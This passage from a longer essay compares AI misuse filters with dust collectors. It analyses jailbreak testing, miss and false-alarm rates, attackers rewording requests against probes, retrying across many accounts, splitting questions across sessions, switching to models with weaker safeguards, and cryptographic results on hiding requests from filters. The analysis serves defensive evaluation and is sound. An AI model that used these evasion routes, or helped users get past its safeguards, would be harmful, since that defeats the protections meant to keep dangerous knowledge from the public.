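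Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one serious attack, which took 30 hours to develop, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the reward programme for the earlier cascade didn't find one either, yet experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

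The cascade also doesn't seem to explain most of the fall in refusals. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its first generation of classifiers, but when it rebuilt the first-generation design for the newer paper, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The single exchange classifier refused less than the production cascade. The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, so it includes any harmful ones that the system was right to stop, although Anthropic's summary describes it as a refusal rate for harmless queries.

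### False alarms and pressure drop

Even a very low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 10 of a million exchanges are harmful and that a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest. It blocks about 500 harmless exchanges. If it also catches all 10 harmful ones, only about 2% of the exchanges it blocks are harmful. In general, with h for the harmful share of exchanges, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

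harmful share of blocked exchanges = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

For half of the blocked exchanges to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, fifty times lower.

A first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic improves these odds for the second. It would pass on 55,000 of the million exchanges, and if those included all 10 harmful ones, one in 5,500 would be harmful instead of one in 100,000. But the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones the probe flagged as suspicious. Refusing 0.05% of all traffic means refusing about 0.9% of what the second stage receives. The second stage resembles a baghouse behind a cyclone, which receives less dust, but dust that is harder to handle.

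The computation a filter uses corresponds fairly well to the pressure drop across a dust collector. If every exchange passes through two filters, their computation adds up, as the pressure drops of two collectors do. The operator can buy more computers, much as a plant can buy a stronger fan so that all the gas still reaches the stack.

Refusals fit the comparison less well because each wrong one withholds an answer the system exists to provide. The loss is also uneven. Every cubic metre of gas in a dust collector needs about the same extra pressure, whereas an average wrong-refusal rate of 0.05% means that 500 of every million people with harmless questions get no answer and the rest are unaffected. Those 500 are unlikely to be a random sample. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the rate could be much higher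 than average among biologists and chemists.

False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the prompts that testers choose. The stack of seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, where separate tests had predicted 60. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) took these prompts from JailbreakBench, where they were written as harmless counterparts to harmful requests, so they resemble dangerous requests far more than ordinary questions do. The undefended model, Vicuna, refused 8% of them.

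Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring unnecessary refusals. The stack refused 398 of them, or 99.5%. The rate predicted from the separate safeguards was 90%, and Vicuna alone refused 16%.

Neither result gives the rate for everyday use. The team had set the thresholds of the simpler filters and probes so that each would block about 1% of 805 general instructions. One probe blocked 1.8% of those instructions but 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts. Anthropic's 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic, most of which probably had nothing to do with weapons. The gap between 0.05% and 83% therefore reflects the choice of prompts as well as the quality of the filters.

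## Dust does not adapt or try again

A collector's overall efficiency depends on its own size-efficiency curve and on the particle sizes in the incoming dust, which the upstream process determines. Real dust varies, for example when a plant changes its fuel, although Turner and colleagues hold the incoming concentration constant in their design equations. But a cyclone's weakness at catching fine dust doesn't make the incoming dust finer. When two collectors run in series, the second receives finer dust only because the first removes the coarse particles. The first adds hardly any fine particles, apart from fragments of brittle ones that break against its wall.

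People can change a harmful request after a refusal, which shifts the mix of requests towards whatever the filter misses. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of requests may therefore not hold once people adapt to the filter.

### Requests that change to suit the filter

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared how often safeguards blocked plain harmful requests with how often they blocked versions that a search program had adapted to each safeguard. On Vicuna, one probe blocked 89% of the plain requests and none of the adapted ones. Even the highest-scoring adapted request fell well below the probe's threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped. On Llama-2, a probe of the same kind blocked 48 of the adapted requests, about half, but only one of those 48 had succeeded against the model without a safeguard.

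Suppose that 100 people each send a plain harmful request to a system with the Vicuna probe, and that a share r of those it blocks come back with a version as well adapted as the ones in the test. Then

share who get past the probe = 11% + 89% × r

If a fifth of them come back, about 29 people get past. If the developer improves the probe so that its miss rate on plain requests falls from 11% to 1%, about 21 people still get past, because nearly all of them succeed on the second try. These figures exaggerate the danger from ordinary users. The search program targeted a known safeguard and tried hundreds of versions of each request, which few people would do by hand, and a model may still refuse a request that gets past the probe.

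Filters also differ in which adaptations they can withstand. The guard model let harmful results through in 3% of attempts by one automated adversary and 19% of attempts by another. The number of tries doesn't explain the difference, since the more successful adversary typically tried 24 versions of a request and the other tried 720. The other six safeguards let less through when facing the adversary with fewer tries, as one would expect. A developer who tested the guard only against the first adversary would have underestimated its miss rate by a factor of six.

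The theory of redundant software has the same weakness as that of dust collectors. Eckhardt and Lee averaged failures over a fixed distribution of inputs, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker chooses the inputs and can look for what the safeguards have in common. Any measured correlation between safeguards therefore describes how they fail together against one particular attacker.

Real users adapt too, and some do it by changing models instead of wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the work involved making a virus more transmissible. When Anthropic's classifier interfered, the platform's developer arranged to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher planning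 experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones. Those classifiers did some good, since Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, warn that people blocked by one model could "shop around" for another. This resembles gas leaking through a hole in a baghouse, except that the leaking gas is no dustier than the rest, whereas a model with weak safeguards attracts the requests that other models refuse.

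### The arithmetic of retries

Persistence can pay even if the attempts never improve. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose p is 0.1%. A single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the developer closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2% per account.

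Somebody who opens 50 accounts has 1,000 attempts again, and a 63% chance. The strength of the limit therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account. At ten minutes each, opening 50 accounts takes a little over eight hours. If an identity check stretches that to a day each, it takes seven weeks.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to include this in tests. People hired to break the safeguards keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

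New accounts can be easy to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. The aim was to copy Claude's abilities, not to build weapons, but 20 attempts from each of 20,000 accounts would total 400,000. The operator of the virology platform also regained access within days of a ban, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

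Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available, and one person can hold many accounts. They don't show how many people tried to get harmful answers or how many came back after a ban.

A limit on attempts can also shut out innocent users, because harmless requests that the filter flags by mistake count toward it. A biologist whose harmless requests are flagged 1% of the time would reach 20 flags after about 2,000 requests. The developer can reduce this problem by counting only recent flags or having somebody review the account, but a patient attacker can then spread attempts over a longer period.

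### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead nine requests in ten can never succeed and the tenth has a 1% chance on each attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%. After 20 attempts each, 1.8% of the requests have succeeded, compared with 2% under equal chances, so a short test could easily fail to distinguish the two cases. After 1,000 attempts each, the figures are 10% and 63%.

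In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, without changing the wording. The answers varied because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A language model acting as judge found a harmful answer to half of the requests within the 100 tries, but had found none in a separate test with one answer per request.

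That result could come from a success chance of about 0.7% on every try, or from a mixture in which half of the requests never succeed. With 1,000 tries, nearly all of the requests would succeed in the first case and still half in the second. The judge may also have made mistakes, and picking one suspicious answer out of 100 makes those mistakes more likely to affect the result. The experiment had no output filter. A filter would check a different answer on each try, so it would also have many chances to miss.

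Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for unequal chances by assuming that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N,

share of requests that have not yet succeeded ≈ c × N^(−α)

where c and α depend on the model, the attack and the set of requests. If α is 0.4, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 leaves about 40% of the remaining requests still unsuccessful. With an equal chance of 0.1% for all of them, it would leave about one in 8,000.

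Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that succeeded less often than another on the first attempt could overtake it by the fifteenth. A miss rate measured on single attempts may therefore not show which of two attacks is more dangerous.

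An attacker who learns what the filter refuses can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success rises over time and the simple formula underestimates it. Anthropic's test of its production cascade found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. That rate is about 200 times lower than the 0.1% used above, and 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have only a 0.5% chance of at least one success. But the tester who found the attack had probably learned from earlier failures, and once it worked, the chance that it would work again was surely far higher than one in 198,000. The average rate is therefore a better guide to the effort of finding an attack than to whether the next attempt will succeed once one is found.

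### Recirculated air and dislodged dust

Some workshops return filtered air to the room instead of sending it up a stack. A particle that gets through the filter then comes back to it later. If its penetration is p on each pass, then

chance that it is still in the air after n passes = p^n

If air recirculates through a filter that catches half of the particles on each pass, ten passes remove 99.9% of them. Repetition helps the filter because escaped particles pass through it again, while captured ones stay out of the air. With an AI output filter, repetition helps the user instead, because a user who gets a refusal can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

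Uneven difficulty slows both processes. In the earlier example with three sizes of dust, 33.1% got through the cyclone in one pass. Ten passes would leave about 3.9% of the dust, nearly all of it 8-micrometre particles, which have a 91% chance of getting through each time. If every particle had the same 33.1% chance, ten passes would leave 0.0016%.

Dust that a filter catches and then loses is the closest counterpart to a retry. Most of the dust that a pulse-jet baghouse shakes loose while the gas is flowing lands back on the cloth instead of falling into the hopper, so it has another chance to get through. Suppose that a particle has a chance p of passing the cloth each time it arrives, and that each time the cloth stops it, there is a chance h that it ends up in the hopper. Then

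chance that it eventually escapes = p / (p + h − ph)

With p at 0.1% and h at 10%, this is about 1%, ten times the chance on a single pass.

The same formula describes a user if h is the chance that a refusal ends the attempts, either because the user gives up or because the developer permanently closes the account. If h is 5%, a user makes about 20 attempts on average and has about a 2% chance of eventually succeeding, almost the same as under a fixed limit of 20. An effective ban removes a user permanently, as the hopper does with dust.

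Dust measured leaving a baghouse over many cleaning cycles includes particles that escaped the tenth time they reached the filter as well as the first, so the measured penetration already accounts for repeated chances. An AI output filter's miss rate usually describes single attempts, so a fairer comparison would use the share of people seeking a harmful answer who eventually get one.

Dislodged dust can also change. Turner and colleagues note that dust that settles back on the bag resists gas flow differently from fresh dust, and that dust dispersed again for a laboratory test may differ from the original in size and electric charge. But the dust doesn't change in response to what the cloth fails to catch. Cleaning often removes dust in patches, and clumps of particles should be easier to catch than separate ones. A person who rewords a request after a refusal is trying to make the new version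 harder to catch.

### How much harmful traffic adapts

The comparison with dust may still work for people who ask once and leave. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful answer, and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. If 990 of them try once and the other 10 try 1,000 times each, on average about one of the 990 and six of the 10 succeed, so the most persistent 1% account for most of the successes. With a limit of 20 attempts that nobody can get around, an average of only 0.2 of those 10 people succeed, and the people who ask once account for most of the successes. An ordinary miss rate would then describe the system fairly well.

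Some evidence suggests that many people who send harmful requests don't adapt much. Piet and colleagues studied ten months of chatbot requests from 2023 and found that a detector still caught 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining, so most attackers can't have been adapting quickly. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 misuse report as notable and novel rather than typical. It also considers openly stated malicious intent a frequent sign that a user isn't very sophisticated.

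None of this shows what share of users are determined. Developers would also struggle to measure that share from their own records, because they are least likely to notice the users who adapt best.

Clymer and colleagues treat determination as a matter of degree. Their model estimates the yearly harm from one kind of misuse as

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the average harm from a success, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards add time to every project, so a person who is willing to spend a given number of hours gets less far.

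How much this helps depends on f. Suppose a safeguard adds 30 hours. If half of the remaining people give up with every extra 10 hours, 12.5% are left after 30 hours. If half give up with every extra 100 hours, 81% are left. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate f, and they call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

The time that safeguards add is easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the expert effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply for some models. But Timm and colleagues found that the cost of defeating them still varied more than a hundredfold between frontier models in July 2026, and that two models remained undefeated in their tests.

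Even an accurate count of determined users would leave out the other people who can use what they discover. Clymer and colleagues warn that somebody with no harmful plans may publish a jailbreak that novices then copy. The developer of the virology platform likewise did the adapting for dozens of customers, who only had to type their requests.

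## Harm can depend on context, encoding and combination

Some harmful answers would get past a filter without any rewording, because their words look harmless. This is a further objection to the comparison with dust, and it runs as follows:

1. A dust collector acts on properties that a particle carries with it, such as its size, density and electric charge.
2. The harm a text does can depend on things outside it: the question it answers, the person who reads it and what that person already knows or owns.
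3. A filter that sees only the text may therefore lack facts it needs.

The first premise is true of cyclones and baghouses. The speed and viscosity of the gas also matter, but identical particles at the same point in the same flow have the same chance of capture, regardless of who would have breathed them in.

Dust does more harm beside a school than over an empty desert, but a collector doesn't need to take location into account because the plant's operators want to remove all of the dust. A text filter has to stop some answers and release others, so it needs whatever information distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones.

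Suppose that fact is missing, and the same answer, word for word, is harmful in one conversation and harmless in another. A filter that reads only the answer must treat both cases alike. If it blocks the answer with probability b, its miss rate on that answer is 1 − b and its false-alarm rate is b, so the two always add up to 1. In general,

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − D

where D measures how far the texts of harmful answers differ from the texts of harmless ones. D is 0 if the same texts occur in both groups in the same proportions, and 1 if the groups have no text in common. (Statisticians call it the total variation distance.) Better training can bring a filter closer to this limit, but only more information can move the limit.

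How much context matters varies from answer to answer. Instructions for boiling an egg are harmless whoever asks for them. This is consistent with the second premise, which says only that harm *can* depend on context. But most of a chatbot's traffic is probably like the egg instructions, and the text is enough to judge whether those answers are harmful.

An answer in code words, such as the earlier one about "food flavorings", is different because a filter that reads the whole conversation can recover the missing fact, which is what the words stand for.

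A chemistry lesson is a harder case. A student revising for an exam and somebody planning to make an explosive could both ask, in the same words, why some reactions speed up as they get hotter, and get the same answer. Their purposes and what else they have differ, but neither difference appears in the conversation, so D stays at 0 for this pair even if the filter checks the question as well as the answer. The harm is also a matter of degree, because the lesson is most useful to somebody who already has nearly everything else.

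### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic has tested how much seeing the conversation helps a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the exchange classifier with the older pair of input and output classifiers, at the same refusal rate on WildChat. An attack counts as a serious failure only if it produces an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, the same test used for the cascades.

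| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older design, but the comparison is based on only 15 failures. If the two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. A 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about one-twentieth to about twice the older design's rate. The interval is probably too narrow, because testers' queries aren't independent.

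The two designs also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older one and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Anthropic doubts this matters much, because its earlier work found that how well a system holds up depends more on the classifiers than on the model behind them. A bigger problem is that the exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers, which raised the compute needed for filtering by about half, so the experiment changed both the classifier's size and the information it had. Running one classifier over the same answers, with and without the questions, would separate the two effects.

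There is still good reason to think that the information available to a classifier matters, because even a larger classifier can't decode a text if the key isn't in its input.

However, disguise also makes the model's answers less accurate. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. The model normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The difference between those two scores worries Anthropic because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

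### What the impossibility theorems prove

A filter can have access to a whole conversation and still be unable to determine its meaning. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove that this can happen to any filter much weaker than the model it guards.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers share the work. The maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solver must square r, keep the remainder after division by n, and repeat this t times to reach

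solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16. Without the shortcut, the solver has to square ten times to get the same number. Cryptographers believe that no shortcut exists for people who don't know the primes, but nobody has proved it. The theorems about prompt filters and output filters both assume there is none.

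The main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a source of harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from the innocent ones and a language model that carries out the harmful requests. Each harmful prompt looks ordinary but contains a request locked in a puzzle. Ball and colleagues construct the model to solve any puzzle it finds in a prompt and carry out the request inside. The filter can't run long enough to solve the puzzle.

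"Efficient" has an exact meaning here. If the model takes about t steps to produce each token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t were a trillion, that would mean far fewer than a million steps. For every such filter,

share of harmful prompts blocked ≤ share of innocent prompts blocked + δ

where δ becomes small as the puzzle's numbers get longer. A filter that refuses 0.05% of innocent prompts would therefore stop barely more than 0.05% of these harmful ones. This is the earlier limit again, except that D now counts only the differences that a filter can find in the time it has.

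Two related theorems cover much slower filters, including ones that use more computation than the model. Here "efficient" means polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the cryptographic key's length. But these theorems assume the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key for attackers to use.

The theorem about output filters applies even if the filter can read both the prompt and the answer and run for longer than the model. According to the theorem, for every model there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some fixed measure, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure, which might take exponentially long to compute. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the consequences an answer turns out to have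 in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients.

That is a real problem, but it differs from somebody asking for a weapon recipe. A recipe is useful only if the person can read it, and in this construction no efficient reader can extract what the answer hides. If a person can understand an answer from the conversation alone, a filter that sees the same conversation can in principle understand it too, given enough computation. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Even the model in the main theorem gives the hidden request the same open answer an ordinary model would, so an output filter might catch what the prompt filter missed.

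Each of these theorems proves that filtering fails for at least one model. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the main theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to jailbreaks, because the malicious model is a new wrapper built around an honest one. They add that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes much more broadly that the results should hold for any filter-based system. That would follow only if every model behaved like the constructed one. Similarly, for any cyclone there is a dust so fine that nearly all of it gets through, but this doesn't tell us what a particular plant emits.

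Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that filters in practice are usually much smaller than the models they guard. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and collaborators got past the filters of several commercial chatbots with a much simpler attack that exploits the same gap in ability between filter and model.

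Fairoze's tests are better evidence about deployed filters than the theorems. The theorems explain why a gap in computing power is dangerous, but they don't establish how large a gap is safe. A filter with 4 billion parameters does about a seventh as much computation per token as a model with 27 billion, and a theorem about powers of t doesn't settle whether a factor of seven is enough. The theorems also cover only filters without access to the model's internals. A probe reads the model's activations, so it might detect a hidden request after the model has decoded it, although nobody has proved that it would.

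### Harmless answers that add up

A chemistry lesson might be of little use to a dangerous reader, but twenty lessons on related subjects might be of much more. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that developers should judge answers by how much they help somebody infer dangerous knowledge, not only by whether each answer is dangerous. For a question with one correct answer, they measure

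leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

where the p's are the person's confidence in the correct answer before and after using the model. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2.0, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as only about 0.02, although confidence grows ninefold in both cases. The weighting reflects the fact that somebody who is still 99.1% unsure hasn't learned much they can use.

Glukhov and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, chosen because a filter would flag them. A small language model played the attacker and a larger, filtered one supplied answers. Innocent-looking questions extracted about 1.5 to 2.4 times as much information as a standard jailbreak and triggered the filter less often, though one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant. Answering an exam question correctly also doesn't show that someone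 could make a weapon, so the experiment measures the flow of information better than the danger.

They also prove a limit on how leakage accumulates. If a mechanism holds the expected leakage from any single answer to at most ε, then for k answers

total leakage ≤ k × ε + a term for how the answers depend on one another

The last term disappears if the answers are suitably independent. To keep the total within a fixed budget, a developer must make ε smaller as the number of questions grows, which makes the system less useful.

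One of their mechanisms makes the cost easy to see. It returns the model's real answer with probability

t = ε / (largest leakage expected from one answer)

and otherwise returns a blank. Suppose that a single answer could leak 1 unit and the developer wants to allow no more than 1 unit over 20 independent answers. Then ε is 0.05, and the system gives a real answer only 5% of the time. Harmless users lose 95% of the value of every question to which the developer applies the mechanism.

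Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism with this guarantee, even a better-designed one, limits what honest users can learn. The limit is strictest for people whose subjects overlap with the dangerous one, so it affects a microbiologist more than a literature student. Because the guarantee covers even the worst possible set of questions, a developer who accepts some risk can restrict honest users less.

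Privacy researchers met the same difficulty. Removing names from a database doesn't make people anonymous, because a few ordinary facts can together identify one person. The total dust from two stacks is the sum of what each emits, so a limit on each stack limits the total. But two AI answers can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, if each is useless without the other.

The obvious remedy is to give the filter more of what a person has asked. An exchange classifier already does this within one conversation. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies people who spread their questions over separate conversations. Its example is a harmless robotics project, for which somebody might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in different conversations. These questions don't resemble one another, and a monitor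 that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for connecting them.

They also examine whether better models make this worse. With R for the probability that the combined answers are harmful, and R* for the same probability if the answers followed the patterns in the training data exactly,

|R − R*| ≤ √(k × Δ / 2)

where k is the number of answers and Δ is the average amount by which the model's predictions fall short of those patterns. With five answers and a Δ of 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 16 percentage points. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, so their risk must lie closer to R*. If the training data contain the scattered parts of something dangerous, R* may be high. The theorem doesn't say that risk always rises with size.

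In an experiment with 600 harmful aims, Liao and colleagues varied only the model that answered the innocent-looking questions. Within both the Qwen and Gemma families, language-model judges tended to rate larger models' combined answers as more useful for the harmful aim. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, yet its combined answers remained competitive with the rest. DeepSeek's model had the highest rate of outright refusal, at 11%, and the judges rated its combined answers as comparatively less harmful. A partial refusal may therefore still provide much of the information that an outright refusal would withhold. The judges only ranked pairs of answers, so the results don't show that anyone could have carried out the plans.

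Liao and colleagues propose a defence that searches stored past questions whenever a new one arrives, then gives a guardrail the new question along with any that may serve the same purpose. Ordinary text search does this badly because it matches subjects and wording, so they trained a small search model, with 22 million parameters, to group questions by purpose. It found related questions better than much larger search models, and guardrails caught more harmful questions with it than with any other trained search model in the comparison.

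This brings back some of the missing information, but the developer has to keep and search people's conversations, and may be unable to connect them if a user opens a new account. A chemistry student's questions over a term also share a purpose, so a filter that checks them together might wrongly flag them when it would have passed each one alone.

No developer can see what a person asked another company's model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself. It concludes that testing models one at a time is inadequate.

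### Vapour that becomes dust after release

In dust collection, too, the harmful particles may not exist yet when the gas reaches the filter. Some material passes through a hot baghouse as vapour, leaves the stack, and turns into solid or liquid particles as it cools and mixes with the outside air. EPA's *M202 Best Practices Handbook* (2020) calls this condensable particulate matter. EPA treats all of it as PM2.5 and adds it to the filterable particles, which are already solid or liquid in the stack, to get a plant's primary particulate emissions.

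The formula for leaks in a baghouse applies here too, with s as the share of the eventual particles that arrive as vapour. Suppose a plant produces 990 kilograms of dust and enough vapour to form another 10 kilograms of particles. A baghouse that catches 99.9% of the dust lets through about 1 kilogram of it, but with the particles formed from vapour, nearly 11 kilograms end up in the air, so total penetration is 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

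A test that only filters the hot gas misses the vapour, so EPA uses two methods in sequence. Method 201A measures filterable particles with equipment that resembles a miniature dust-collection train. It draws a sample of gas through a cyclone that removes particles larger than PM10, a second cyclone that removes those larger than PM2.5, and a filter inside the stack (EPA, 2018). Method 202 measures the vapour that passes through the filter. The tester cools the filtered gas in a condenser, collects the condensed material in glass vessels and on another filter, extracts it with water and a solvent, dries it and weighs what remains (EPA, 2016).

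The test has to imitate what happens outdoors, and it can do so inaccurately. The original version bubbled the gas through water. According to Power Magazine, sulphur dioxide reacted in the water to form sulphates that would not have formed in the stack, so the test significantly overestimated emissions. The revised version, which EPA adopted in 2010, starts with dry vessels to reduce this error. Gene Y. (2024), in *U.S. EPA Issues Memo on Adjusting Condensable PM Test Results*, reports that the agency has since issued a correction for ammonium sulphate, which can also distort the results. Another approach mixes the sampled gas with clean air, which, according to a draft method from the standards body ASTM, approximately simulates what happens to stack gas as it enters the atmosphere.

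Condensable matter weakens the argument's first premise, because whether something counts as a particle can depend on conditions beyond the filter. Answers that use code words are a fairly close counterpart. Chilling the gas reveals particles that the hot filter could not catch, much as reading the question reveals a meaning that the answer alone doesn't show. Both checks can also produce false positives, such as the sulphates in the early test or an innocent metaphor that a classifier treats as code.

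The comparison fails for the chemistry lesson. A vapour keeps its chemical composition, and the outside air cools it in much the same way whoever lives nearby, so one test in chilled glassware can represent conditions across the whole neighbourhood. The readers of a lesson differ in what they intend and what they already know, and no test of the lesson itself can reproduce those differences.

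## Blocking an answer does not remove the information

By the conservation of mass, every gram of dust that enters a collector either stays there or leaves with the gas. Over a period long enough to ignore changes in the dust held on the bags,

dust in = dust collected + dust out

If 1,000 kilograms of dust enter a collector and 990 end up in the hopper, the other 10 went up the stack. Somebody still has to take the 990 kilograms away, but nobody downwind will breathe them. More dust will arrive tomorrow, but it will come from new coal.

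As with dust, the harmful answers that a filter blocks and those it releases add up to the total produced. The information in the answers doesn't balance this way. Blocking an answer leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can write the same answer for the next person who asks. An answer that escapes can also be copied. Escaped dust thins out as it drifts, and the part that one neighbour inhales is no longer there for another, but a thousand people can each have a complete copy of an escaped recipe while the person who first obtained it keeps theirs.

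People can copy whole models as well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of safeguards for downloadable models, quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are public. Even without the weights, people can copy much of what a model can do by training a second model on its answers, and whoever runs the second model decides which filters it has, if any. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats this copying as a safety issue.

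### Harm per exposure and harm from one leak

How much copying matters depends on the kind of harm. *Per-exposure harm*, such as the harm from abuse or encouragement of self-harm, grows with how many people see an output and how often. *Single-leak harm* is harm that one leaked copy can cause in full, as with a working recipe for a weapon.

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 harmful answers in a year and a filter catches 99% of them, so about 10 escape. If each answer would have harmed one reader, the filter has prevented about 99% of the harm. If any one of them is enough to cause all of it, what matters is

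chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − m)^N

where m is the miss rate and N is the number of harmful answers. This is the formula for retries, applied to everybody's requests together. With m at 1% and N at 1,000, the chance is above 99.99%, so the filter has prevented almost nothing. Keeping it below 1% takes a miss rate of about 1 in 100,000.

| Miss rate | Average number of escapes | Per-exposure harm remaining | Chance of at least one leak |
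|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Improving the filter from 10% misses to 1% removes nine-tenths of the remaining per-exposure harm but has no visible effect on the chance of a leak. Further down the table, where the average number of escapes is well below one, a filter that misses a tenth as much makes a leak about a tenth as likely, so both kinds of harm fall roughly in proportion to the miss rate, as dust emissions do with a better collector. The chance of a leak therefore depends as much on the number of harmful answers as on the miss rate. If the model wrote only 10 harmful answers a year, a 1% miss rate would give a 9.6% chance of a leak.

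The table assumes that misses are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 answers are 10 texts, each written 100 times, and that the filter either blocks or passes all copies of a text. An average of 10 answers a year still escape, but the chance of any leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Most years have no leak, and in a year that does, usually 100 copies of one text get out. Clustering doesn't change average per-exposure harm, but it greatly reduces the chance of any leak.

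Some outputs combine both kinds of harm. A well-written scam message harms each person who falls for it, but a criminal needs the model to write it only once and can then send it to a million people. The filter can act only on the first copy. Blocking 99% of such messages would probably prevent less than 99% of the harm, because criminals whose requests fail can use a message that someone else obtained. Each message that gets through would then reach more victims than it would have without the filter.

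### How harm from dust grows with dose

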